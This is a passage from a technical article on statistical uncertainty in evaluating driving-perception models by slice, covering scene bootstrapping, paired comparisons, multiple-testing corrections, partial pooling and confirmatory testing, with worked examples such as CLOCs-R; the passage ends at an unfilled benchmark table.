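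### Resampling whole scenes

For a simple average, there is a formula that takes the clustering into account without a separate estimate of $\rho$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests with related questions. In driving terms, with $s_{i,c}$ the score of case $i$ in scene $c$ and $\bar s$ the overall average, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

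On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this standard error was 3.05 times the one that ignored the passages.

AP isn't an average over cases, so this formula doesn't apply to it. The bootstrap works for almost any metric, because it imitates the collection of new test sets by drawing from the scenes at hand:

1. Draw 20 scenes at random from the 20 in the test set, with replacement. Some scenes will appear two or three times and others not at all.
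2. Keep all the far cars in the drawn scenes, treating repeated scenes as separate recordings. Compute both models' scores from scratch and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times.
4. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

Drawing individual boxes or frames would give an interval that is far too narrow. In almost every draw, each of the 20 scenes would supply about 35 to 65 of the 1,000 boxes, so the draws would not reflect how the results might change if the team had recorded more traffic jams or fewer sunny days. In the example, the interval for a model's average error would be about a quarter of its proper width. Drawing pixels would make it even narrower, because one car can cover thousands of them.

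The same mistake can occur outside driving. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026) has about 120,000 microscope frames from only 36 wells of cells. It avoids a significance test on the frames because the p-value would be implausibly small.

Scenes may not be independent either. Driving datasets often cut one long drive into many scenes, which share a city, a day and a vehicle. For nuScenes, *FactorJEPA* (2026) therefore resamples the recording logs and then the scenes. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, calculate separate intervals for driving scores from scenes and from logs. If the interval from logs is much wider, the scenes from a single drive have a lot in common.

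The bootstrap also needs enough units to draw from. With 20 scenes, the interval for a simple average is roughly 9% too narrow. With five drives, only 126 different draws are possible, so the result is little more than a rough indication.

### Comparing models on the same cases

Each model's average error has a standard error of 0.50 m. If the two models had run on different sets of scenes, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.50^2} = 0.71$ m, and the new detector's gain of 0.6 m could easily be due to chance.

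But both detectors ran on the same scenes, and a scene that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The team can subtract one model's average error from the other's within each scene, which removes most of the difficulty they share. The variance of the average paired difference over $b$ scenes is

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B}{b}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two models' scene averages and $r$ is the correlation between them. In the example, both standard deviations are 2.24 m. If $r$ is 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.71 to 0.22 m:

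| | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenes | 0.71 m | −0.8 to 2.0 m |
| Same scenes, paired | 0.22 m | 0.1 to 1.1 m |

When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction $r$. Here the reduction is 90%, so without pairing the team would need 200 scenes per model to get the same precision. Jiang and colleagues found that depth models tend to fail on the same images, which suggests that $r$ is often high in depth estimation.

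Separate error bars for two models ignore the correlation between their results on the same data. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) warns that, when two methods are tested on the same data, their error bars can overlap even if the difference between them is statistically significant.

The appropriate design effect also changes when models are compared on the same cases. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four language models, five times each. Answers to the same prompt were so similar that, for estimating a single percentage, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. But giving every model the same prompts made comparisons between the models more precise. A team comparing two detectors should therefore estimate $\rho$ from the differences between their results, not from each detector's errors separately.

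### Testing the interaction

Suppose the new detector's gain is significant for cars beyond 100 m but not for nearer cars. To conclude that the detector helps more at long range, we would still need to test the difference between the two gains, which is called an interaction.

The statisticians Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, drew attention to this mistake. Gelman's blog post *the difference* (2005) gives a simple example with two independent experiments:

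| | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effect | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.012 |
| Second effect | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 15 | 14.1 | 1.1 | 0.29 |

The first effect is clearly significant and the second clearly isn't, but the difference of 15 between them could easily be chance. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that the same problem arises further from the usual cut-off of 0.05. Even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two equally precise experiments don't show that the effects differ.

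The 14.1 comes from $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, which is correct only if the two estimates are independent. Near and far cars usually appear in the same scenes, so the two gains may rise and fall together. The standard error of the difference would be 10 if their correlation were 0.5, and 17.3 if it were −0.5. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation if the team computes both gains from the same drawn scenes and subtracts one from the other. Night and day slices normally come from different scenes, so the team can resample those separately.

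Whether an improvement differs between slices can also depend on the scale. If a new depth model cuts the error from 1.0 to 0.8 m on near pixels and from 10 to 8 m on far ones, the gain in metres is ten times as large on far pixels, but the percentage gain is 20% in both slices. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) note in *meval* that AP depends on the proportion of real cases in the data, so AP values from groups with different proportions aren't comparable. The same improvement in a detector's confidences can therefore change AP by a different amount in a far slice with many false boxes per real car than it would nearby.

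Zhu and colleagues define their interaction as one gain minus another and point out that it is a reversal only if the two gains have opposite signs. So to show that one detector is better nearby and the other far away, a team needs a clear result in each slice.

### Noise from training

All the intervals so far describe the noise from the choice of test scenes, with the two trained models held fixed. But training also involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so running the same code again produces a slightly different model.

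Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A company choosing between two finished models needs to account only for test-set noise, because it will use those exact models. Researchers who claim that a new training method is better also have to show that the gain would persist if the models were retrained.

Suppose that each detector's average error on far cars varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. With one run of each, the standard error from training alone is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.4 = 0.57$ m. Adding the test-set noise brings it to 0.61 m, so the gain of 0.6 m is no longer convincing. With five runs of each, the combined standard error would be 0.34 m. More runs reduce only the training noise, and more scenes reduce only the test-set noise. Training noise is probably larger on rare slices than on the whole test set, since the training data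 contains few examples of them.

*AcousticBEV* (2026), a method for locating vehicles by sound, combines the noise from test scenes and from training in one interval. It resamples its 24 test scenes 10,000 times, each time picking one of the trained versions of every method at random. *SceneFactory-3D* (2026), which tests driving safety in simulation, gives an interval over simulated worlds for each trained model and reports the spread over four training runs separately. With separate figures, a team can tell whether to collect more scenes or train more models. However, four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and resampling them doesn't add new runs.

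### What the slice could have detected

A slice result with an interval around zero may mean that the models are equally good or that the slice is too small to tell. The minimum detectable effect helps separate these cases. It is the smallest true difference that a test would find with a given probability, usually 80%. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the formula

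$$\text{MDE} = (t_{0.975} + t_{0.80})\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{b}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $b$ is the number of independent units. The two $t$ values come from a standard table and add up to about 2.8 for large samples. In the example, the 20 scene differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 m, which gives

$$\text{MDE} = (2.09 + 0.86) \times \frac{1.0}{\sqrt{20}} = 0.66 \text{ m}$$

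A true gain of 0.6 m is slightly below this, so the test would miss it more than a quarter of the time. Detecting a gain of 0.3 m would take about 90 scenes. Statistically significant results from such a small slice also tend to exaggerate the true gain, because smaller estimates don't reach significance.

Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference between the gains in two slices, takes even more data. If the slices are equally large and independent, the difference between their gains has twice the variance of either gain. To detect a difference half as large as the gain in one slice, a team would need eight times as many scenes in each slice as it would need to detect that gain.

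These calculations are best done before the test, using a standard deviation from earlier data. In an example from Miller, a language-model test needs 727 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. Miller reports 969 because the example uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference, but its assumptions imply 1/12.

Rare failures sometimes leave nothing to average. If a detector misses none of $n$ independent cars, its true miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

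$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about $3/n$ after zero failures in $n$ independent cases. For 1,000 independent cars, the limit would be 0.3%. But the cars in the example come from 20 scenes, and the team can't estimate how strongly misses cluster from data with no misses. The cautious option is to count scenes instead of cars. The 95% upper limit for the share of scenes with at least one miss is then 14% ($3/n$ gives 15%). To show that fewer than 1% of scenes contain a miss, the team would need about 300 independent scenes without one.

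### A worked case: CLOCs-R

The radar tests by Beuck and colleagues are a good worked example because they include scene-bootstrap intervals and a detailed account of the data's weaknesses. Their method, CLOCs-R, starts with boxes from the lidar detector SECOND. A small network then adjusts each box's confidence using evidence from the camera and the radar. The network can't add or move boxes, so it can improve AP only by ranking them better.

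They chose four range bins before testing and expected radar to help most at long range. Their main score averages AP over the four nuScenes distance limits. These are the results on the 21 daytime validation scenes, with CLOCs-R in its final version:

| Distance | Cars | SECOND (lidar only) | CLOCs-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 2,474 | 0.909 | 0.922 |
| 30–50 m | 1,470 | 0.664 | 0.704 |
| 50–100 m | 6,908 | 0.615 | 0.609 |
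| 100–200 m | 6,777 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| All | 17,669 | 0.556 | 0.551 |

CLOCs-R is ahead in three of the four bins but slightly behind overall. The largest gain is at 30–50 m, where only 8% of the cars are.

In the first version, the network replaced SECOND's confidences, and adding the camera lowered the score at distances beyond 50 m. After looking at the validation results, Beuck and colleagues had the network correct SECOND's confidences instead, which recovered most of the loss. They adopted this change because it passed a test on 13 other scenes they had held out from the training data.

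They calculated 95% intervals by drawing scenes 1,000 times:

| Difference in score | Validation | Held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| CLOCs-R minus SECOND, 30–50 m | +0.040 [0.016, 0.063] | +0.010 [−0.005, 0.022] |
| CLOCs-R minus SECOND, beyond 50 m | −0.007 [−0.026, 0.012] | +0.002 [−0.010, 0.018] |
| Effect of radar in the final version, beyond 50 m | +0.003 [0.000, 0.005] | +0.004 [0.002, 0.006] |
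| First version without radar minus SECOND, beyond 50 m | −0.034 [−0.057, −0.011] | −0.010 [−0.023, 0.008] |

**Independent cases.** The 21 validation scenes come from only five drives, and the drive mentioned in the previous section supplies 83% of the cars beyond 50 m. This makes the slice as concentrated as one drawn from fewer than 1.5 equally large drives. Beuck and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals treat scenes as independent and are probably too narrow.

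The gain at 30–50 m is well above zero on the validation scenes. It doesn't depend on the later change to the method, since the first version already scored 0.698 at this range. That version scored 0.693 without radar, so most of the gain comes from the camera.

On the held-out scenes, the gain is only a quarter as large, and its interval includes zero. That alone doesn't show that the two gains differ, for the reason Gelman and Stern gave. The difference between them is 0.030, with an interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.057. This excludes zero, but the published intervals are probably too narrow, so chance could still explain the difference. The two sets of scenes also differ in source and labeling. Most of the held-out scenes come from drives that also supplied training scenes, and the held-out labels follow a different convention.

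The paper gives no interval for the interaction, which is the difference between the gains at 30–50 m and beyond 50 m, but the published intervals allow a rough calculation. On the validation scenes, the difference is 0.047, and even with the least favourable correlation between the two gains, its interval would run from about 0.005 to 0.09. On the held-out scenes, the difference is only 0.008, and the interval easily includes zero. So there is some evidence that CLOCs-R helps more at 30–50 m, but it comes from five drives and the held-out scenes don't confirm it. The evidence also needs to meet a stricter test because 30–50 m was one of four bins, and the team had expected the main benefit elsewhere.

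The effect of radar beyond 50 m is positive in both sets, but its very narrow intervals leave out training noise. The score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.004. With three runs of each version, training noise alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.003, which is as large as the effect. The three runs also capture only the variation from training the small network, since they all use the same trained lidar and camera detectors.

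Beyond 50 m, the interval for CLOCs-R's difference from SECOND implies a standard error of about 0.010, so a true difference would have to be about 0.027 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Beuck and colleagues correctly describe the two as statistically tied, but the data can't exclude a loss of 0.02.

Three findings may explain why the extra sensors help so little at 100–200 m. Only 8% of the real cars there have a well-placed camera box with a confidence above 0.5, compared with 97% within 30 m. Radar returns appear near 62% of the real cars that SECOND found, but also near 39% of its false boxes. And SECOND is almost perfect at this range on the frames it trained on, so the small network had few mistakes to learn from.

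### Differences that resampling can't reveal

Beuck and colleagues also compared SECOND's results on aiMotive with its results on KITTI, using a separately trained version for each dataset. Within 70.4 m, the limit of the KITTI version, SECOND has a lower overall AP on aiMotive, although it does about as well or better in each bin (a box needs an IoU of 0.3 seen from above):

| Distance | aiMotive | KITTI |
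|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 30–50 m | 0.847 | 0.867 |
| 50–70.4 m | 0.738 | 0.481 |
| 0–70.4 m | 0.867 | 0.929 |

The aiMotive detector's overall score is lower because of a mix effect. On aiMotive, 47% of the cars within 70.4 m are in the farthest bin, compared with 9% on KITTI. A narrow interval around each overall score would only have made it look more certain that the aiMotive detector was worse.

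Under a stricter rule, which requires a 3D IoU of 0.7, the gap widens to 0.158 on aiMotive against 0.704 on KITTI. Much of this gap comes from the labels. Software produced most of the aiMotive training labels, and 43% of the cars in them are exactly 4.00 m long. Human annotators labelled the validation scenes, where the median car length is 4.37 m and no car is exactly 4.00 m long. The detector learned the sizes in the training labels, and its boxes are also about 0.2 m too wide. If a car is 4.37 m long and 1.8 m wide, a perfectly centred box of 4.00 m by 2.0 m has an IoU of only 0.83 seen from above, which leaves little room for error in position.

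Resampling the same validation scenes can't reveal this problem, because every sample contains the same kind of labels. Beuck and colleagues found it by comparing the box sizes in the two sets, and used looser matching rules for their main results.

### Current guidance on error bars

Official guidance on these questions has so far focused on language models. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Uncertainty intervals are wider for generalized accuracy because they also include the random variation from choosing the questions.

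If a driving detector always gives the same output for the same image, its score on a fixed set of scenes has no sampling error. Bootstrapping over scenes estimates the uncertainty in claims about similar scenes that nobody has recorded. Neither the zero-width interval for the fixed set nor the bootstrap interval covers scenes from a different population, such as another country's roads.

A separate NIST draft from January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has a section on analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies working on AI measurement, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The report recommends power analysis to check whether a test has enough questions, but does not cover how to interpret results.

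Typical evaluations still fall short of this advice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Software now makes the calculations easier. *evalci* (2026) offers paired and clustered comparisons for language-model tests, and according to its documentation, every method in it is decades old. The package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) puts more emphasis on intervals for the differences between models than on p-values.

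The driving benchmark *PlanContext* (2026) follows the same principles. It tests 23 models on 5,911 scenes, each under one or more conditions. It resamples whole scenes 10,000 times, keeping each scene's conditions together and using the same draws for every model. The model OneVL leads ChainFlow-VLA by 4.17 points, with an interval of 0.74 to 7.43. From second to seventh place, the interval for the gap between each model and the next includes zero, so their exact order is uncertain. The second and seventh models may still differ clearly, because small gaps can add up.

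## Many slices and small slices

Beuck and colleagues compared CLOCs-R with SECOND in only four range bins. Combining four distances with three kinds of light and three kinds of weather would give 36 slices, some with hardly any scenes. Testing more slices makes a team more likely to find a difference that is only noise, and scores are less reliable in slices with fewer cases.

### False findings from searching

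Suppose two detectors are equally good everywhere, and a team compares them in 20 independent slices at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The number of tests includes those the team ran but left out of the paper, because the team could have reported a result from any of them.

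The usual remedy is to demand smaller p-values. Here are three ways of doing so for a comparison in six slices. Each cell gives the limit for the p-value and whether the result counts as a finding:

| Slice | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 100 m | 0.004 | 0.0083, yes | 0.0083, yes | 0.0083, yes |
| Night | 0.009 | 0.0083, no | 0.0100, yes | 0.0167, yes |
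| Rain | 0.026 | 0.0083, no | 0.0125, no | 0.0250, yes |
| Tunnels | 0.031 | 0.0083, no | 0.0167, no | 0.0333, yes |
| Low sun | 0.045 | 0.0083, no | 0.0250, no | 0.0417, no |
| Junctions | 0.640 | 0.0083, no | 0.0500, no | 0.0500, no |

Without any correction, the first five slices would all count as findings.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the p-value limit for every slice. This keeps the chance of even one false finding, called the familywise error rate, at 5% or less.

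*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives the same guarantee with looser limits. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. In his example with ten tests, the Bonferroni correction detects both of two moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's method detects both 57% of the time. Holm concluded that his method should always replace Bonferroni's for testing, although it can't make confidence intervals narrower.

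The third method comes from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995). It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the findings. The limit for the $i$-th smallest of $m$ p-values is $0.05\,i/m$. The method finds the largest p-value that is within its own limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Rain therefore counts in the table even though its p-value of 0.026 is slightly above its limit.

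Benjamini and Hochberg applied their method to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments, which reported 15 comparisons without any correction. The p-value for the difference in deaths was 0.0095, above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but within their limit of 0.0133. They considered their method suitable for comparing treatments in many subgroups, where doctors need a separate recommendation for each and can tolerate a few wrong ones.

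The false discovery rate has a weakness, though. If the team added 14 slices where everyone already knew the new detector was better, the limit for low sun would rise from 0.0417 to 0.0475, and low sun would become a finding without any new evidence about it. The team should therefore decide before testing which slices belong together. The original proof also assumes independent tests, but night and rain slices often share scenes. Bonferroni's and Holm's guarantees hold whether or not the tests are independent.

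### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial in which more than 17,000 patients with a suspected heart attack took either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the number of deaths from vascular causes:

| Star sign | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
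| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin clearly saved lives overall but seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini. The researchers produced this result on purpose by looking at all 12 signs and combining the ones with unpromising results. For Capricorns, aspirin seemed to halve the death rate.

Even the interaction test recommended in the previous section would be misleading here. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for Libra and Gemini and to lower them by 28% for the other signs. Comparing the two effects gives a p-value of about 0.002, but that value is valid only if somebody chose the two signs in advance. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of 12, and multiplying by 66 raises the p-value to about 0.13.

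Peto warns that subgroup analyses also miss many real differences. He suggests three partial remedies:

- Researchers can name one subgroup in advance and predict the direction of the difference. Several trials did this for clot-dissolving drugs, which doctors expected to work better the sooner patients received them.
- They can assume that the overall percentage benefit applies roughly to every subgroup, and give little weight to each subgroup's own result.
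- They can look at a related outcome with a clearer overall result, such as the return of a cancer instead of death. A driving team might similarly count near misses as well as collisions.

### The gap between the best and worst slice

Papers often summarise slice results by the gap between the highest and lowest score. Noise makes this gap too large on average, because the best slice has usually been lucky and the worst unlucky. For example, a detector might classify 90% of objects correctly in every slice. With 225 independent objects per slice, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The expected gap then depends on the number of slices:

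| Slices | Expected gap with no real differences |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points |
| 50 | 9.0 points |

A reported gap of 6 points between ten slices of this size doesn't show a real difference between them. Splitting a dataset by 50 towns will also tend to produce a larger gap than splitting it by five kinds of weather, especially since each town has fewer cases.

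Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every measure of group differences they examined, including the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean. For the variance between groups, they could calculate the bias exactly. The expected variance of the measured scores is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. Their correction, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, subtracts the second part:

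$$\hat V = \max\Big(0,\; V_{\text{measured}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{SE}_k^2\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of slices and $\text{SE}_k$ is the standard error in slice $k$. If the ten measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, their variance is 6.25. Subtracting the sampling variance of $2^2 = 4$ leaves 2.25, so the true accuracies probably have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. That estimate is uncertain, because ten slices with the same true accuracy would produce a measured variance at least this large about 12% of the time.

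An ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong interval for this variance. It draws new samples from data that already contain noise, and so adds the noise a second time. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice as much from each bootstrap sample. For an accuracy of $y$ measured on $n$ cases, they subtract the average over the slices of

$$\frac{2y(1-y)}{n} - \frac{y(1-y)}{n^2}$$

They tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. A 95% interval should contain the true variance 95% of the time:

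| True accuracies | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 0% | 0% | 99% to 100% |
| From 10% to 90% | 10% to 15% | 60% to 68% | 93% to 95% |

They then split the results of an income prediction model by age and race. The smallest of the eight age groups contained only 0.1% of the test data. The share of high earners that the model identified seemed to differ significantly between groups until they applied the correction. The intervals for the differences then included zero, so the data could not rule out equal performance.

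The correction works only if the standard errors are right. In the earlier example with 50 boxes per scene, a team that treated the boxes as independent would subtract only about 6% of the noise.

Small slices also distort some measures of calibration. Sutariya and Petersen warn that the most common measure, expected calibration error, changes with the number of cases even if the model is equally well calibrated on every slice. Their software includes a corrected version.

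### Estimating the score of a small slice

The variance calculation also shows how much of an extreme result is likely to persist on new data. In the example, true differences account for 2.25 of the total variance of 6.25, or 36%. If a slice scores 5 points below average, the best guess is that it will score 1.8 points below average on new scenes.

Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, builds this into the estimate by moving each slice's score towards the overall average:

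$$\hat\mu_k = \bar y + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}\,(y_k - \bar y)$$

Here $y_k$ is the measured score in slice $k$, $\bar y$ is the average, $\sigma_k$ is the slice's standard error and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores. Suppose that the average accuracy is 90%, that $\tau$ is 3 points, and that the detector scores 76% both in tunnels and in rain:

| | Cases | Standard error | Measured | Weight of own score | Pooled estimate |
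|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | 25 | 6 points | 76% | 0.2 | 87.2% |
| Rain | 400 | 1.5 points | 76% | 0.8 | 78.8% |

The low score in rain is mostly real, while the one in tunnels could largely be bad luck.

This formula treats all slices alike. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, also use what slices have in common. To estimate accuracy at night, in rain and beyond 100 m, for instance, their method could draw on all the night, rain and far slices. It fits a regression to the measured scores by minimising

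$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $Z_a$ is the measured score of group $a$ and $\phi^a$ lists its properties, including one that identifies the exact combination. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes the coefficients $\theta$ towards zero. With no penalty, every group keeps its own measured score. With a very large one, all groups get the same estimate. Cross-validation picks a value in between.

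Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They repeatedly drew 5,000 admissions from a much larger set, so they could compare each estimate with a nearly exact answer. They divided patients by race, age and gender into 32 groups, almost half of which had fewer than 25 cases. In one sample, only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. The regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially in groups of up to 25, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without becoming less reliable. Simple partial pooling did about as well, but the team knew of no standard way to compute confidence intervals for it.

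The same paper examined five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings. Error rates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women, and the regression estimates for both groups were closer to the average. When the team treated the recordings as independent, race and gender had a significant interaction. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers. When the team used one average per speaker, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, while the differences by race and by gender remained.

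*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) is a related method that separately estimates how much scores vary with each property and with each combination of properties. It sets these amounts using a formula that estimates the resulting error from the available data, so it needs no cross-validation. It can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same model, which need to share only each group's average score and size.

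On hospital and income data, SureMap beat separate estimates, structured regression and an older form of shrinkage, with the largest gains in small groups. On speech data, it did about as well as the older form of shrinkage. Khodak and colleagues then trained an income model on data from California and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. Combining results across states typically halved the error compared with separate estimates, although the error rose in two states. In a similar test with 20 sets of speech recordings, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and combining results helped even with only two sets.

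These methods have not yet become standard. The medical studies from 2025 and 2026 described below still estimate each group separately.

### How pooling can hide a failure

Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate differences between groups, which can make a model look fairer than it is. Both papers measure success by the average error over many groups, which adds to this risk.

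Suppose a detector has a true accuracy of 90% in 19 slices and 70% in one, and each measurement has a standard error of 6 points. Separate estimates are off by 4.8 points on average. Partial pooling, given the correct average and variance, reduces this to 2.3 points, about the same improvement that SureMap achieved across states. But its estimate for the failing slice averages 82%, which hides more than half of the 20-point gap between that slice and the others.

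The formula does this because it assumes that true scores follow a bell curve around the average, which makes a single very bad slice extremely unlikely. But real failures often have a specific cause, such as a camera that works poorly in tunnels. Structured methods preserve a failure better if many slices share it. If a detector does badly at night in all weathers, each night slice provides evidence about the others. Most of the evidence for a failure that occurs only on left turns on wet roads at night comes from that one small slice, so the estimate moves far towards the average.

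A team can reduce the risk by reporting the measured score, the number of scenes and an interval next to the pooled estimate. Pooling is useful for ranking many small slices or predicting their typical performance, but it's a poor basis for declaring a particular slice safe.

### Confirming a slice on new data

As with a baseline's worst cases, the simplest protection is to test on separate data. A team could look through 200 slices in half of its recordings, pick the five most worrying and test only those in the other half. The Bonferroni limit for each slice would then be 0.01, instead of 0.00025 for testing all 200. Each half must contain whole scenes, or preferably whole drives.

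Before the second step, the team has to settle the metric, the direction of the expected difference and the rule that defines each slice. A rule such as "sun less than 10° above the horizon" can be applied to new recordings, unlike a hand-picked list of bad images. Splitting the data makes the standard errors in each half about 40% larger, so new recordings are better if the team can get them.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (October 2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They then ran a simplified version of the slice discovery method Domino on 22,263 validation images, which produced 15 groups. They assigned each of 22,281 separate test images to one of these groups and compared the model's accuracy in each group with its accuracy on all the other images.

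Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy differed significantly from the rest in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and in 8 of the 17 recorded ones. The team tested many possible characteristics to describe the groups, using the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method because a false lead matters less there than a false claim about accuracy.

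The worst group needs careful interpretation because the method forms groups partly from the model's own predictions. In this group, the model classified almost every image as positive, so it recognised 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Any group of images with high predicted probabilities will show this pattern, even if the probabilities are correct. The model is often wrong on the test images in this group, but this doesn't show that a better model could do much better on them.

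Another group, with an accuracy of 76%, contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on this group without giving it any pacemaker labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on images with and without an enlarged heart) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker images. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. The study's significance tests also treat images as independent, although many patients in this collection have several images.

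For slices that researchers define themselves, Sutariya and Petersen's meval toolbox, released in December 2025, automates much of the testing. It does the following:

1. It forms groups from recorded properties and their combinations, and leaves out those below a minimum size.
2. It compares each group with a contrasting group instead of comparing every pair. With ten groups, this means 10 tests instead of 45.
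3. It shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, taking the standard error into account.
4. It applies Holm's correction to the resulting p-values.

When a slice combines several properties, the toolbox compares it with a group that differs in all of them. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25, which leaves out young men and older women. A user who wants to know whether the model fails young women in particular would need a different comparison.

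In a test on skin lesions, the model's accuracy differed significantly between groups, but its AUC did not. Sutariya and Petersen attribute the accuracy difference mainly to the groups' different shares of malignant lesions. In a second test, with 1,757 chest X-rays, the share of healthy patients the model correctly identified (its specificity) differed by race, but AUC again did not differ significantly. The model separated healthy from ill patients about equally well in each group, but the same cut-off produced different kinds of mistakes. Adjusting the cut-off might therefore help more than retraining the model.

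### Could strict correction hide a real danger?

These corrections set a stricter limit, which makes failures even harder to detect in rare slices, where data is already scarce. Suppose a slice has just enough scenes for an 80% chance of detecting a real failure at the 5% level. If the team tests 100 slices and applies the Bonferroni correction, that chance falls to about 25%. The slice would need 2.4 times as many scenes to bring it back to 80%.

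Even an uncorrected test is useless on very small slices. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) checked a model that detects a narrowed heart valve in ultrasound scans. The dataset's three test sets each contained four or five scans from Black patients, and the model's balanced accuracy on them was 33%, 83% and 67%. The 95% interval ran from 0% to 100%. Feeney and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to call the model valid for these patients, and asked for more data.

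A team can handle this well by separating exploratory results from confirmatory ones. The exploratory list ranks slices by how bad they look and how much harm a failure would do, without requiring statistical significance. A false alarm here may waste a few days of recording, but ignoring a real failure may lead to a death. The team then collects more scenes for the worrying slices and applies a strict test to the new data. Targeted recording is far more efficient than general driving. If tunnels make up 1% of ordinary driving, a team would need about 6,000 ordinary scenes to get 60 in tunnels, but it could record those 60 directly.

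The objection is also much weaker if the burden of proof is reversed, so that a company approves a detector only if the data from every slice rule out an unacceptable miss rate at the 5% level. The company then doesn't need to correct for the number of slices. A detector with a dangerous slice would have to pass the test in that slice, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are. A slice with too little data would fail the test even if the detector had no misses there. If the detector missed nothing in five tunnel scenes, for example, the share of tunnel scenes with a miss could still be as high as 45%, so the company would have to record more tunnels or keep the vehicle out of them.

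## Reporting slice results in benchmarks

A company that wants to approve a detector slice by slice needs to know, for example, how many tunnel scenes the test contained and what the detector missed in them. The main benchmarks define slices but seldom publish these details. None of the seven benchmarks in this table reports uncertainty intervals for its slice scores.

| Benchmark | Slices | What decides the rank | Counts next to slice scores |
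|---|---|---|---|
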